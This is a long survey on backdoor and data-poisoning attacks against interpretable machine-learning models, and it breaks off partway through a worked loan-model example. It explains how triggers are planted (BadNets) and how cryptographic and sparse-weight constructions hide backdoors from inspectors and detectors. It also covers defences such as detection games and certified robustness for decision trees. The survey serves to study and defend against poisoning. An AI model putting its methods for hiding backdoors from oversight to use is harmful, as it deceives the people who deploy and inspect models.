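# Backdoor attacks on interpretable models, and whether built-in interpretability protects against poisoning

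## Backdoors, poisoning and models built to be interpretable

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from its training data, so anyone who can change the data can change the behaviour. In data poisoning, an attacker alters part of the training set to make the trained model behave as the attacker wants. Some poisoning simply makes the model worse, which its owner will probably notice. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model handles ordinary inputs correctly and gives the attacker's chosen output only when the input carries a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, a backdoored road-sign classifier might read every sign correctly except stop signs with a yellow sticker on them.

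Researchers also build models whose workings people can follow, such as small decision trees, networks that compare an image with stored examples, and networks that name the concepts in an image before classifying it. People might naturally expect such a model to leave less room for a hidden behaviour, or at least expect someone who reads the model to find it.

### The BadNets recipe

The standard way to plant a backdoor comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They began with a network that reads handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy. They copied a random fraction of the training images and lit up a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, where the clean images are always dark. They labelled each copy with the digit they wanted the trigger to produce, added the copies to the training set and retrained the network. Some runs needed a different step size or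 batch size to converge, but the training was otherwise ordinary.

The attack works because training reduces the error on poisoned and clean examples alike. The bright pixel perfectly predicts the false label, so a network that fits the whole training set learns to classify by the digit's shape when the pixel is dark and by the pixel when it is lit. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in the worst case the network failed to output the attacker's chosen digit for 0.09% of images with the bright pixel. The attack still succeeded when images with the bright pixel made up only 10% of the training data.

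They then attacked a classifier of American road signs, using a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The backdoored network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. When they stuck a real Post-it on a real stop sign near their office, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

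A buyer can't detect the backdoor in either network by testing it on held-out images, because those images don't contain the trigger. Another kind of check is needed, and inspecting how the model works is the obvious candidate. Gu and colleagues attribute the stealth of backdoors to the difficulty of explaining what neural networks do. In the road-sign network, three groups of neurons became active only when the trigger was present. But the researchers found them by comparing activations on images with and without the trigger, which requires already knowing what the trigger is.

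### Measures and labels

Studies of backdoors report much the same quantities, which *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines formally. The poisoning rate is the fraction of training examples that the attacker alters. Clean accuracy is the probability that the model correctly labels a test input without the trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the probability that the model assigns a test input with the trigger to the target class, which is the output the attacker wants.

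Under the last definition, an accurate model with no backdoor scores above zero if the test set includes inputs that already belong to the target class. With ten equally common classes, it scores about 10%, provided the trigger does not change its predictions. Experimenters often leave out inputs from the target class for this reason. Some attacks also have no single target class. In their "all-to-all" attack, Gu and colleagues trained a network to label each digit as the next one up when the trigger was present, and it did so on more than 99% of images with the trigger.

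BadNets is a dirty-label attack, meaning that the poisoned examples carry false labels, so a person inspecting the data might spot a 7 labelled as a 1. In a clean-label attack the labels stay correct. The attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, or otherwise keeps each image consistent with its label. The model is then less likely to learn the trigger, because the object in the image predicts the label just as well. The attacker can counter this by distorting the images slightly, which makes the object harder to learn from and the trigger relatively easier.

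Triggers also vary. Abbasi and colleagues describe patches, patterns blended faintly over the whole image, natural-looking reflections, slight warps, and triggers computed separately for each input. This variety matters a lot to anyone hoping to see a trigger in a model's explanation, because a warp, unlike a patch, has no specific location in the image to point to.

### What the attacker can touch

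*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) assumes the weakest kind of attacker, one who can only supply data. This malicious data provider alters some images and their labels, but has no control over training and does not know what kind of model the victim will train.

An attacker who controls training can do more than one who can only poison the data. In the main scenario of *BadNets*, a user sends the design of a network to an outside company, which trains it and returns the weights. The company can poison the data, change the learning rate or rewrite the whole training procedure, as long as the result passes the user's accuracy test.

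An attacker may also edit a finished model. Gu and colleagues used an edit to strengthen the backdoor in a network for American signs that a user would retrain on Swedish ones. Before handing it over, they multiplied the input weights of the backdoor neurons by 20. After retraining, accuracy on stamped signs was 45.1%, compared with 61.6% without the edit, but accuracy on clean signs was lower too (68.3% against 74.9%). Abbasi and colleagues also list tampered files in public model repositories and hardware faults that flip single bits of a stored weight. Cleaning the training data can't catch edits like these, because any evidence of them is in the model.

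The attacker's knowledge of the victim model also matters. A model may withstand an ordinary attack, which ignores its architecture, but still be vulnerable to a tailored attack that exploits it.

In the outsourcing scenario, the user chooses the architecture, which restricts the attacker. An attacker would ideally attach a separate network that detects the trigger and overrides the answer, but the user would see the extra part. The attacker therefore has to fit the detector into the weights of the architecture the user chose. Choosing an interpretable architecture restricts the attacker further. How much freedom the attacker keeps depends on which parts of the architecture a person can read.

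### Interpretable by construction, or explained afterwards

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training, such as a saliency map, which colours the parts of an image that most affected the prediction. An intrinsically interpretable model instead computes its prediction through parts that people are meant to read.

Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that explaining a black box is very different from using a model built to be interpretable. A post-hoc explanation can't match the original model everywhere, because then it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user doesn't know when. It may also give too little detail to be useful. Rudin shows two saliency maps for one photograph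 of a dog, one as evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same.

An intrinsically interpretable model closes this gap, at least in principle. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025), a study of text classifiers, attributes this advantage to the model predicting from the explanation itself. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) showed that post-hoc methods have a further weakness, because a backdoor can falsify the explanation along with the prediction.

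### Five families in one scheme

*Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) uses a notation for interpretable networks that can also describe simpler models. An encoder f turns the raw input x into numbers, a readable layer g turns those numbers into something a person can understand, and a final classifier h turns that into an answer, so the prediction is h(g(f(x))). "Readable" can mean that a person can read the rule a part follows, or only the values it produces for a given input.

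**Small decision trees and rule lists** hardly need an encoder, because their inputs are already meaningful quantities such as age. The encoder f does nothing, g is a set of yes-or-no conditions and h is the answer attached to each. A person can read the whole model. One of Rudin's examples predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. The answer is yes for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three; otherwise it is no. The algorithm behind it, CORELS, minimises the share of training examples the list gets wrong plus a penalty λ for every rule. With λ at 0.01, an extra rule must correct at least 1% of the training set to be worth including. So if the poisoning rate is below λ, a separate rule for the trigger is not worth including, although the trigger might still become part of a rule that is there anyway.

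**Prototype-based networks** classify an image by its resemblance to learned example parts. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, in which f is a convolutional network that encodes each patch of the image as a vector. The layer g holds ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species. For each prototype, it finds the nearest patch, at distance d, and computes the score log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant, so a close match scores high. The classifier h is a weighted sum of the scores. During training, the algorithm replaces each prototype with the nearest encoded patch from a training image of the same class, so that a person can see the part of the image each prototype represents.

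A person can read the prototypes and the weights in the last layer, h, but not the encoder, f. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of these models, gives three reasons to consider ProtoPNet interpretable: its last layer is linear, its decision rests only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two hold by construction. The third depends on f, because the model treats two patches as similar when f encodes them similarly, even if they look different to a person.

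**Concept bottleneck models** predict named concepts and then predict the label from those concepts alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained one on bird photographs with 112 attributes such as wing colour, and another on knee X-rays with ten clinical findings such as bone spurs. Here f is an image network, g is its concept layer, and h predicts the label from the concepts. For the birds, h is a single linear layer, which a person can read. For the X-rays, it is a small three-layer network, which is much harder to read. A user can correct a concept, for example by marking a bone spur as absent, and see how the prediction changes.

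The concept values are readable, but explaining them requires understanding f. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. Koh and colleagues propose measuring concept accuracy on held-out data, but caution that badly learned concepts can look accurate if that data is skewed. A held-out set that never contains the trigger is skewed in this way.

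**Rationale models** work on text. In the original design, from *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016), a generator takes a whole beer review as input and selects a few words, and a second network predicts the rating from those words only. Here f is the generator's network, g is the selection and h is the second network. Training penalises long or scattered selections, but the generator gets no labels showing which words are right. Even so, for ratings of a beer's appearance, it selected 14% of the text, and 96% of the selected words came from sentences about appearance.

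Only the selected words are readable, since both f and h are neural networks. But the design limits what a trigger word can do. If the generator drops the word, h never receives it, so the word can affect h's output only by changing which other words the generator selects.

**Neuro-symbolic models** join a neural network to written logical rules. One example is DeepProbLog, a programming language from Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018). A typical task is to add two handwritten digits. The network f processes each image to produce g, the probability of each digit from 0 to 9, and a short program h defines addition. To find the probability that the sum is 8, the system multiplies the probabilities of the two digits in each pair that adds up to 8, then adds the products. A person can read h and the values of g, but not f. Manhaeve and colleagues trained the system on sums alone, without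 labels for the single digits, so training did not directly check the digit probabilities. Corallo and colleagues point to a known failure, the "reasoning shortcut", in which a model satisfies the rules while its concepts carry the wrong meanings.

In interpretable models other than trees and rule lists, the trigger enters through a neural network that nobody can read. For example, if a trigger makes the encoder of an addition model treat a 3 as a 7, the model's program will still add the 7 correctly, so someone who studies the program will find no fault in it.

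### Who believes that openness protects

The plainest statements of the belief that built-in interpretability protects models come from researchers who doubt it. Baniecki and Biecek describe a common belief that intrinsically interpretable networks better resist both accidental errors and deliberate manipulation, and they cite Rudin among the sources of a general consensus that interpretability brings safety. Their own experiments show that a prototype-based network can hide a trigger. Corallo and colleagues report that people often consider neuro-symbolic models robust by design. They trace part of this reputation to results on noisy data and on data that differs from the training set, but those tests don't involve an attacker.

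Rudin's case for interpretable models is narrower than its reputation. Rudin is concerned with decisions such as bail and medical diagnosis, and claims that interpretable models are often as accurate as opaque ones, that their explanations are faithful, and that people can find mistakes in them. The best evidence for the last claim comes from Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. Because the team could interpret the results, they found and corrected problems in the dataset, which improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did.

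One of the examples resembles a backdoor. Researchers noticed that a network for reading chest X-rays was relying on the word "portable", printed on images from a certain type of machine. Rudin writes that with an interpretable model, or even an explained one, the problem "would never have gone unnoticed". Much like a backdoor trigger, the printed word sways the prediction despite having no medical content. But it was visible on ordinary images, so anyone who looked at a few explanations had a fair chance of noticing it, whereas an attacker chooses a mark that ordinary images lack.

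Rudin's article does not discuss poisoning or backdoors. The closest it comes is a reply to companies that keep their models secret to stop people from gaming them. Rudin answers that a model people can game was probably badly designed, and that improving one's credit score ought to mean becoming more creditworthy. This reply concerns people who adapt to a model's rules, not an attacker who writes a rule into the model. Rudin also argues, against those who value black boxes for uncovering hidden patterns, that an interpretable model might find and use the same patterns. Since a trigger that predicts a label perfectly is such a pattern, this argument suggests that an interpretable model might learn a backdoor too.

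Self-explaining models are moving into fields that routinely deal with attackers. Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, present XSEC, a prototype-based network for detecting malicious PDF files, phishing websites, network intrusions and other malware, with an average accuracy of 97.33% over five tasks. They argue that post-hoc methods are slow, can give different explanations for the same input, and may not reflect what the model computed. They want explanations to be faithful, sparse, stable and fast. Their criteria don't include resistance to tampering with the training data, although a malware detector learns partly from files that attackers wrote.

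### Three questions

"Interpretable models are safer against backdoors" runs together claims that can be true or false separately.

Built-in interpretability could protect against poisoning by making a backdoor harder to plant. An experimenter can test this by poisoning an interpretable model and an opaque one in the same way and comparing the attack success rates. Any such protection would come from the constraint on the model's form, so it wouldn't depend on anyone inspecting the model.

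Another is that global inspection reveals the backdoor: a person or a program examines the whole model (all its rules, prototypes or weights) and finds the planted part without ever seeing a triggered input. Whether this works depends partly on the model's size. Rudin describes loan models made of hundreds of alternative conditions, any one of which is enough for a refusal, and points out that a rejected applicant needs to see only the one that applied. That is a good explanation for the applicant, but a planted condition could sit among the hundreds and never appear in the explanations given to ordinary applicants.

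The remaining claim is that local inspection reveals the backdoor when it fires, because the explanation of the triggered prediction shows the sticker, the odd word or the wrong concept. The reader doesn't have to inspect the rest of the model, but this only works if someone reads that explanation before acting on the prediction. A system that screens network traffic makes far more predictions than its analysts can review.

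## What can be proved about hiding and detecting backdoors

An experiment can show that one detection method missed a backdoor, but only a proof can show that no method would reliably find it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first such proofs. It used the standard approach in cryptography, showing that anyone who could reliably detect its backdoors could also solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

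Their example is a bank that hires a dishonest company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key, which lets it get any customer's application approved by altering it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the model, can distinguish the company's classifier from an honestly trained one. In the weaker version of this definition, the inspector can only submit inputs and see the outputs (black-box access). In the stronger version, the inspector also sees every weight (white-box access).

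### A backdoor locked with a signature

The black-box construction works for any classifier. It uses a digital signature scheme, which gives its owner a secret key for signing messages and a public key that anyone can use to check signatures. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature, even after seeing signatures on many other messages.

The attacker treats one part of every input as a message and the rest as a possible signature on it. The attacker installs a circuit alongside the original classifier that checks the signature with the public key. On almost every ordinary input, the check fails and the model returns the original classifier's answer. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker signs the message part and writes the signature into the rest of the input. The check then succeeds, and the circuit replaces the classifier's answer with one the attacker chose.

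The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. If they do, nobody without the secret key can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help in making new ones. Retraining may not remove the backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues also showed how to rebuild any network with one extra layer so that gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built the signature attack for image classifiers and found that it worked, though checking the signatures added considerable computation.

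Someone who can read the model can detect the backdoor much more easily. They still couldn't find an input that triggers the signature checker, but they could see the checker itself, since the construction doesn't hide it. An interpretable architecture does help against this attack, because a list of ten rules is too short to contain a signature checker.

### Hidden with every weight in view

The white-box construction is for networks with one hidden layer, trained by a method called random Fourier features. Training starts by drawing random directions g₁, …, gₘ from a Gaussian distribution, along with random offsets b₁, …, bₘ, and never changes them afterwards. For an input x, hidden unit i computes cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)), where ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the inner product. Training then fits a weighted sum of the hidden units, and the sign of the sum is the network's output.

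The attacker follows this procedure on the user's own data and changes only the random draw. The attacker picks a secret key k and draws the directions so that each ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a period, which flips its sign. Because all the hidden units change sign, their weighted sum does too, and this flips the answer.

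An inspector would have to distinguish these directions from ones drawn honestly from a Gaussian to detect the cheating. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this is as hard as the Continuous Learning With Errors problem. That problem is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Much of post-quantum cryptography relies on the difficulty of the same lattice problems. The guarantee holds even if the user has the training data and sees the random numbers.

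They gave a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The attacker draws random weights that vary slightly more than normal along one secret direction, which involves only a few coordinates. Detecting such a direction is the sparse PCA problem. This problem is assumed to be hard based on the planted clique conjecture, according to which no efficient algorithm can detect a small group of mutually connected nodes hidden in a random graph.

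These are among the most exposed neural networks, since they have a single hidden layer, the output is a weighted sum, and the user can look up every number. But even without tampering, each gᵢ is an arbitrary direction, so an inspector can't say in advance what it should be, and a tampered one doesn't look out of place. Rules in a short list are easier to judge, because someone who reads "yes if more than three prior offences" can ask whether the rule makes sense, and would be startled to find one about the last digit of a loan amount. Besides access to the model, an inspector needs some idea of what a part is for to notice that it is wrong.

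The random-features backdoor is well hidden but of limited use to an attacker. Anyone who has a single triggered input and its original can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. The key also gives its holder no real advantage, according to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), because someone without it can efficiently find inputs that fool the network at least as well.

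### Extensions to modern networks

The 2022 theorems on random-feature networks, which nobody deploys for serious image recognition, left open whether a trained, multi-layer network could hide a backdoor equally well. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) addressed this question for a small convolutional network, ResNet-18 (a larger convolutional network) and a vision transformer. In the paper's setup, the attacker publishes a pre-trained model and may change any weight. The defender knows the attack algorithm and sees all the weights, but doesn't know the trigger or the target class.

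The attack changes only the fully connected layers at the end of the network, not the encoder. It first searches for a faint pattern, changing each pixel by at most 24 steps out of 255, that pushes the encoder's output along a secret sparse direction. It then adds random multiples of that direction to some of the weights in the first fully connected layer. That layer passes the signal to the next along a new sparse direction, and this repeats until the last layer, which boosts the target class most. Finally, the attack hides the changed weights with Gaussian noise.

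The proof compares the backdoored network with a copy that received only the noise, and shows that telling the two apart is at least as hard as sparse PCA. The noise barely affects predictions (the noisy and original networks agreed on 97.2% to almost 100% of images), so Choudhary and colleagues argue that any sound detector must pass the noisy copy and therefore can't reliably flag the backdoored one. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that ordinary training doesn't produce networks with this noise. A detector that must never flag a harmless model does have to pass the noisy copy. But the objection matters for a buyer who can tolerate false alarms, who might reject any model with unexplained noise in its weights. The proof doesn't show that the noise itself is undetectable.

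In the experiments, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, was 99.5% for the small network, 93.5% for ResNet-18 and 99.6% for the transformer. On German road signs it ranged from 60.8% to 75.0%, with large differences between runs. Three existing detectors did little better than chance, flagging backdoored and clean models at rates that differed by about 12 percentage points on average. However, the backdoor lowered ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.8% to 78.3%, while the copy with noise alone stayed at 86.8%. Anyone who knows what accuracy to expect could use that gap to tell the two copies apart. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes what happens as the layers grow ever wider, but it means the theorem is a poor guide to networks of this size.

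Eggen and colleagues planted their backdoor along a direction that the network had already learned. They trained a simple classifier to separate the network's internal activations for a source class from those for a target class, and took the direction that best separated them. Interpretability researchers use such directions, called concept activation vectors, to study what a network represents. Strengthening the weights along a sparse version of this direction made the network much more sensitive to a matching trigger. In ResNet18, the trigger made the network classify one type of white blood cell as another 96% of the time, compared with 19% on the clean network. The backdoor contributed little in some other cases, such as a transformer trained on tissue images, where one trigger already succeeded 96% of the time without it.

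They conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable but have no proof. The earlier proofs needed the secret direction to be random, but here an inspector could estimate it. Even without a proof, the result is a problem for interpretability, because an inspector who found this direction would see that it separates two real classes and might well take it for ordinary learned structure.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove that a backdoor can be hidden even from inspectors with unlimited computing power. Their theorem covers deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random Gaussian matrix A that compresses n input numbers into m. The later layers may be trained, but must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. The attacker picks a random vector z of plus and minus ones, then draws A so that Az is almost zero. Adding z to any input therefore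 produces a different input with almost the same output, though the attacker can't choose what that output is.

Matrices of this shape almost always have such a z even without a backdoor, but finding one is hard under standard lattice assumptions. The backdoored network therefore contains nothing unusual, and the attacker differs from everyone else only in knowing a z. Of all these constructions, this one shows most clearly that someone can see a model without knowing what it can do. Even an inspector with unlimited time can distinguish the backdoored network from an honest one only with an advantage of about √(m/n), which vanishes as the compression increases.

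### The detection game

So far the inspector has had the model but no triggered input. To use a backdoor, an attacker must eventually submit one, and a defender might catch it then. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game between an attacker and a defender. The models are functions that map n bits to 0 or 1 and belong to a known class, such as decision trees up to a certain size. "Trigger" here means one complete input, whereas a BadNets trigger is a pattern that works on many inputs.

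1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input, or f* with x*. The defender sees the complete description of the function, can sample more inputs with the function's answers, and must accept or reject.

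The defender wins by accepting the clean pair or rejecting the backdoored one, and also wins if the attacker broke the rule in step 3. A defender who guesses wins half the time. A class is defendable if some method lets the defender win with probability close to 1 against every attacker.

The defender has a chance because the trigger is random. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. If the attacker could choose f after seeing the trigger x*, they could pick the f that outputs 1 on x* and an f* that outputs 1 on some other random input. The backdoor would then change the output on x* from 1 to the usual 0. With or without the backdoor, the defender would see a function and an apparently unrelated input, and could only guess.

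If the defender has unlimited time, the outcome depends almost entirely on how flexible the class is. Flexibility is usually measured by the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender can win with probability approaching 1 exactly when ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. The defender relearns the function several times, each time from a small sample of the function's own answers. These samples usually miss the few inputs where the attacker changed the answer. Each relearned function then predicts the answer on the suspicious input, and the defender rejects if most predictions disagree with the answer the function actually gave.

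This helps simple models whether or not people can interpret them. An inflexible function can't make an exception for one input without becoming unusual enough for relearning to detect it. In general, the method takes exponential time, but a version of it is efficient for classes of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently.

For polynomial-size circuits, however, Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. These circuits are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates whose size grows at most polynomially with n, and they can express essentially any practical computation. The proof assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling circuits so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two circuits that compute the same function.

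The attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random to anyone without its key, and scrambles the circuit that computes it. Once the trigger input x* is known, the attacker modifies the key so that it works everywhere except on x* and reveals nothing about the correct answer there. The attacker then writes the opposite answer for x* into the circuit and scrambles the result. The defender has the whole circuit and the trigger input, but can't tell that the answer is wrong. So for general circuits, local inspection of the model's workings can fail as completely as global inspection.

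### Why a decision tree gives the trigger away

Decision trees are much easier to defend. Christiano and colleagues' detector follows the input down the tree, counts the different variables tested on the way, and rejects the input if there are too many. It doesn't run the tree on any other inputs, and it takes about as long as one prediction.

For trees with at most s leaves and a permitted error rate of δ, the detector rejects an input if it reaches a leaf at a depth d where 2^(−d) ≤ δ/s. The proof requires ε, the fraction of inputs on which the attacker may change the answer, to be below δ²/s². For example, if the trees have at most 100 leaves and the defender accepts an error rate of 5%, the detector rejects any input that reaches a leaf at depth 11 or more, and the attacker may change the answer on fewer than one input in 4 million.

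1. All inputs are equally likely, so each test splits them in half. A leaf at depth 11 receives one input in 2,048, and deeper leaves receive fewer.
2. With at most 100 leaves, all those at depth 11 or more together receive less than 5% of inputs. So the detector rarely rejects a clean input.
3. Chance draws the trigger after the attacker has chosen the original tree. With at least 95% probability, then, the trigger reaches a leaf at depth 10 or less in that tree.
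4. Now take every input that matches the trigger on all the variables tested on its path through either tree. These inputs reach the same two leaves as the trigger, so the trees disagree on all of them. If the two depths are d and d*, they make up at least 2^−(d + d*) of all inputs.
5. The attacker may change fewer than one input in 4 million, so d + d* must be at least 22. Since d is at most 10, d* is at least 12, and the detector rejects the trigger.

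A rare exception needs many conditions to single it out. The backdoored tree must test any of these that the original tree didn't, and the added tests appear on the path a reader would follow to understand the prediction. This also limits what an attacker can plant in a very small tree. If no path in either tree is longer than four tests, two trees that disagree anywhere must disagree on at least one input in 256, which ordinary testing would soon reveal.

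This is the clearest formal case in which a simple, readable kind of model helps the defender, but it needs strong assumptions. The trigger must be chosen at random, the attacker may change only a tiny share of the model's answers, and the tree's size must be bounded. Most importantly, the inputs must be uniformly distributed bits. The proof uses this assumption to show that inputs rarely reach deep leaves. Independent variables might be enough, but real data rarely meets such conditions. In the clean BadNets digit images, for example, the corner pixel is always dark, so a tree could hold a backdoor behind a single test of that pixel, at depth 1, on a branch that no clean image reaches. A natural fix would be to count how many clean examples reach each leaf. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar detectors work for related models, perhaps even on non-uniform inputs, but their theorem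 doesn't cover these cases.

A model built from readable parts can still hide a backdoor. A Boolean formula combines variables with AND and OR, and a reader can follow each step. Christiano and colleagues describe a backdoored formula whose trigger can't be detected by looking for a gate that receives an unusual combination of inputs. The original function is "xₙ AND xₙ₋₁". The backdoored formula differs from it on only one input, but its terms are nested so that every gate receives every possible combination at least one time in eight. The backdoor is easy to see when the same function is rewritten as "(x₁ AND x₂ AND … AND xₙ₋₁) OR (xₙ AND xₙ₋₁)". So even in a model that people can read line by line, how easily they find a backdoor may depend on how the attacker wrote it down.

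A class of functions can be defendable without being readable. Christiano and colleagues also constructed a class of random-looking functions in which any two differ on about half of all inputs. The defender wins by always accepting, because the attacker has no nearly identical function to switch to.

### Certificates against poisoned training data

In the detection game the attacker edits the model directly, but a poisoner can only influence it through the learning algorithm. When that algorithm is simple enough, a defender can sometimes prove that the poisoning didn't change what the model predicts. Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, present Antidote, a tool that does this for one prediction at a time. They chose decision trees partly because people widely use them as interpretable models and partly because the usual algorithms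 for learning them involve no randomness.

The attacker may have contributed up to n of the training examples, and nobody knows which. The clean training set is therefore the current one with at most n examples removed. If the trees learned from all such subsets give an input the same label, the attacker's examples can't have changed that label. This model of poisoning covers BadNets, which adds copies of training examples stamped with a trigger, but not an attacker who overwrites the labels of genuine examples, since removing those examples wouldn't restore the originals.

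Checking every subset is infeasible because removing up to 10 of 1,000 examples can produce about 10²³ different subsets. Antidote instead uses abstract interpretation, a technique from program verification that runs a program on a description of many possible values at once. The description may include impossible values but never leaves out a possible one.

Drews and colleagues illustrate this with 13 points on a line, each black or white, and a tree with a single test. The best test is "x ≤ 10", which sends seven white points and two black ones to the left, and four black points to the right. The tree therefore labels the input 5 as white, with probability 7/9. Suppose an attacker contributed up to two of the points. Trying every case would mean training 92 trees. Antidote instead computes the best and worst score each possible test could have after two removals, and keeps every test that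 could score best. In this example, "x ≤ 10" always remains a best choice. Removing two white points from the left leaves five of seven white, and removing both black points leaves only white ones. The probability of white therefore lies between 0.71 and 1, so the label is white in every case.

For deeper trees, Antidote repeats the process only along the path the input takes, which greatly reduces the computation. The ranges grow looser at each step, so it sometimes fails to certify a safe prediction, but the proofs it does produce are sound.

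The largest example Drews and colleagues highlight comes from MNIST-1-7, a set of handwritten ones and sevens. In 90 seconds, Antidote proved that the tree would classify one image as a seven even if an attacker had contributed up to 192 training examples. Checking this by brute force would have meant training about 10⁴³² trees. They tested Antidote on five datasets and certified some predictions on each, in some cases against attackers who contributed more than 1% of the data.

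If a trigger works only because of n or fewer poisoned examples, removing them changes the prediction, so Antidote can't certify the prediction. A certified prediction is therefore the one that a tree trained on clean data would have made, even if the input carries a trigger. A missing certificate doesn't prove that there is a backdoor, because the method is imprecise and may fail to certify a safe prediction. The protection comes from a learning algorithm simple enough to analyse, and doesn't require anyone to read the tree. Experiments that poison small trees are needed to show how they fare beyond the certified range.

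### What stays open when the encoder is a deep network

The results for trees don't extend to prototype-based networks or concept bottleneck models, because their encoders aren't readable. For example, a concept bottleneck model for birds might use a small decision tree to predict the species from 112 concepts. If a trigger made the encoder label a black wing as yellow, the tree would receive a list of concepts that many clean images also produce. That list would follow a short path through the tree, so the depth test would accept it.

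Antidote has a similar limitation. It takes the features of each training example as given, but poisoned data also changes the encoder that computes the concepts. Bounding every possible run of gradient descent on a deep network is far harder than bounding a short series of splits. (ConceptGuard, a defence for concept bottleneck models, has a certificate of its own.)

The impossibility results apply only partly to interpretable models. If the encoder can be any polynomial-size circuit, so can the whole model, because the attacker could make one concept equal to the label. The class as a whole is then no easier to defend in the detection game than circuits are. But the impossibility theorem concerns an attacker who builds the worst possible model by hand. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, though they find it more plausible that a trained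 network could be obfuscated in a looser sense.

The sparse attack of Choudhary and colleagues is closer to a practical threat. It changes fully connected layers, which a concept bottleneck model can use to compute its concepts from the encoder's features. The undetectability argument concerns how the weights vary, regardless of what the outputs represent, so an attacker might use the same method to switch on a concept instead of a class. The readable layer above the concepts is a less promising place to hide a backdoor, because the proof requires wide layers and the knee X-ray model has only ten concepts.

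In a prototype-based network, the prototypes are also hard to tamper with unnoticed, because each should equal the encoding of a patch from a real training image, and anyone with those images can check this. The encoder is therefore the obvious place to hide a backdoor. There is no proof that any of these constructions can hide one in an ordinarily trained convolutional encoder, but the positive results don't rule it out.

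The theorems also leave out a human inspector's ability to check the model's answers against what they can see. In the detection game, the defender knows the model, the input and the model's answers on other inputs, but has no independent source of correct answers. Someone checking a bird classifier can judge the photograph for themselves. If the model predicts a yellow wing for a black bird, they can see that the concept is wrong without examining the weights, however well the attacker has hidden the cause. To get past such an inspector, an attacker would have to use concepts that are hard to check by eye, or a trigger that leaves the visible ones correct.

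## Poisoning models small enough to read in full

Small decision trees, rule lists and linear models have no encoder to hide a backdoor in, so anything an attacker plants ends up in a rule or weight that a person can read. But the training algorithm may still learn the backdoor, and a reader who sees it has to recognise that it doesn't belong. A loan model with two yes-or-no inputs can show both problems.

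### A backdoor in a loan model

Suppose a lender has 100 past applications. The input u records whether the applicant had a steady income. The lender rejected all 50 applicants without a steady income (u = 0) and approved all 50 with one (u = 1). A second input, t, is a rare flag that none of these applicants has. The attacker adds five records with u = 0, t = 1 and the label "approve", so the poisoning rate is 5 in 105, or 4.8%.

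A tree-learning algorithm looks for the test that splits the records into the most uniform groups. Drews and colleagues note that the CART algorithm measures uniformity by Gini impurity, the sum of p(1 − p) over the labels, where p is each label's share of the group. With two labels, the impurity is 0 for a uniform group and 0.5 for an evenly mixed one. CART averages the impurity of the two groups, weighted by their size, and picks the test with the lowest result.

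- Splitting on u puts 50 approvals on one side, with impurity 0. The other side has 50 rejections and 5 approvals, with impurity 2 × (5/55) × (50/55) ≈ 0.165. The weighted average is (55/105) × 0.165 ≈ 0.087.
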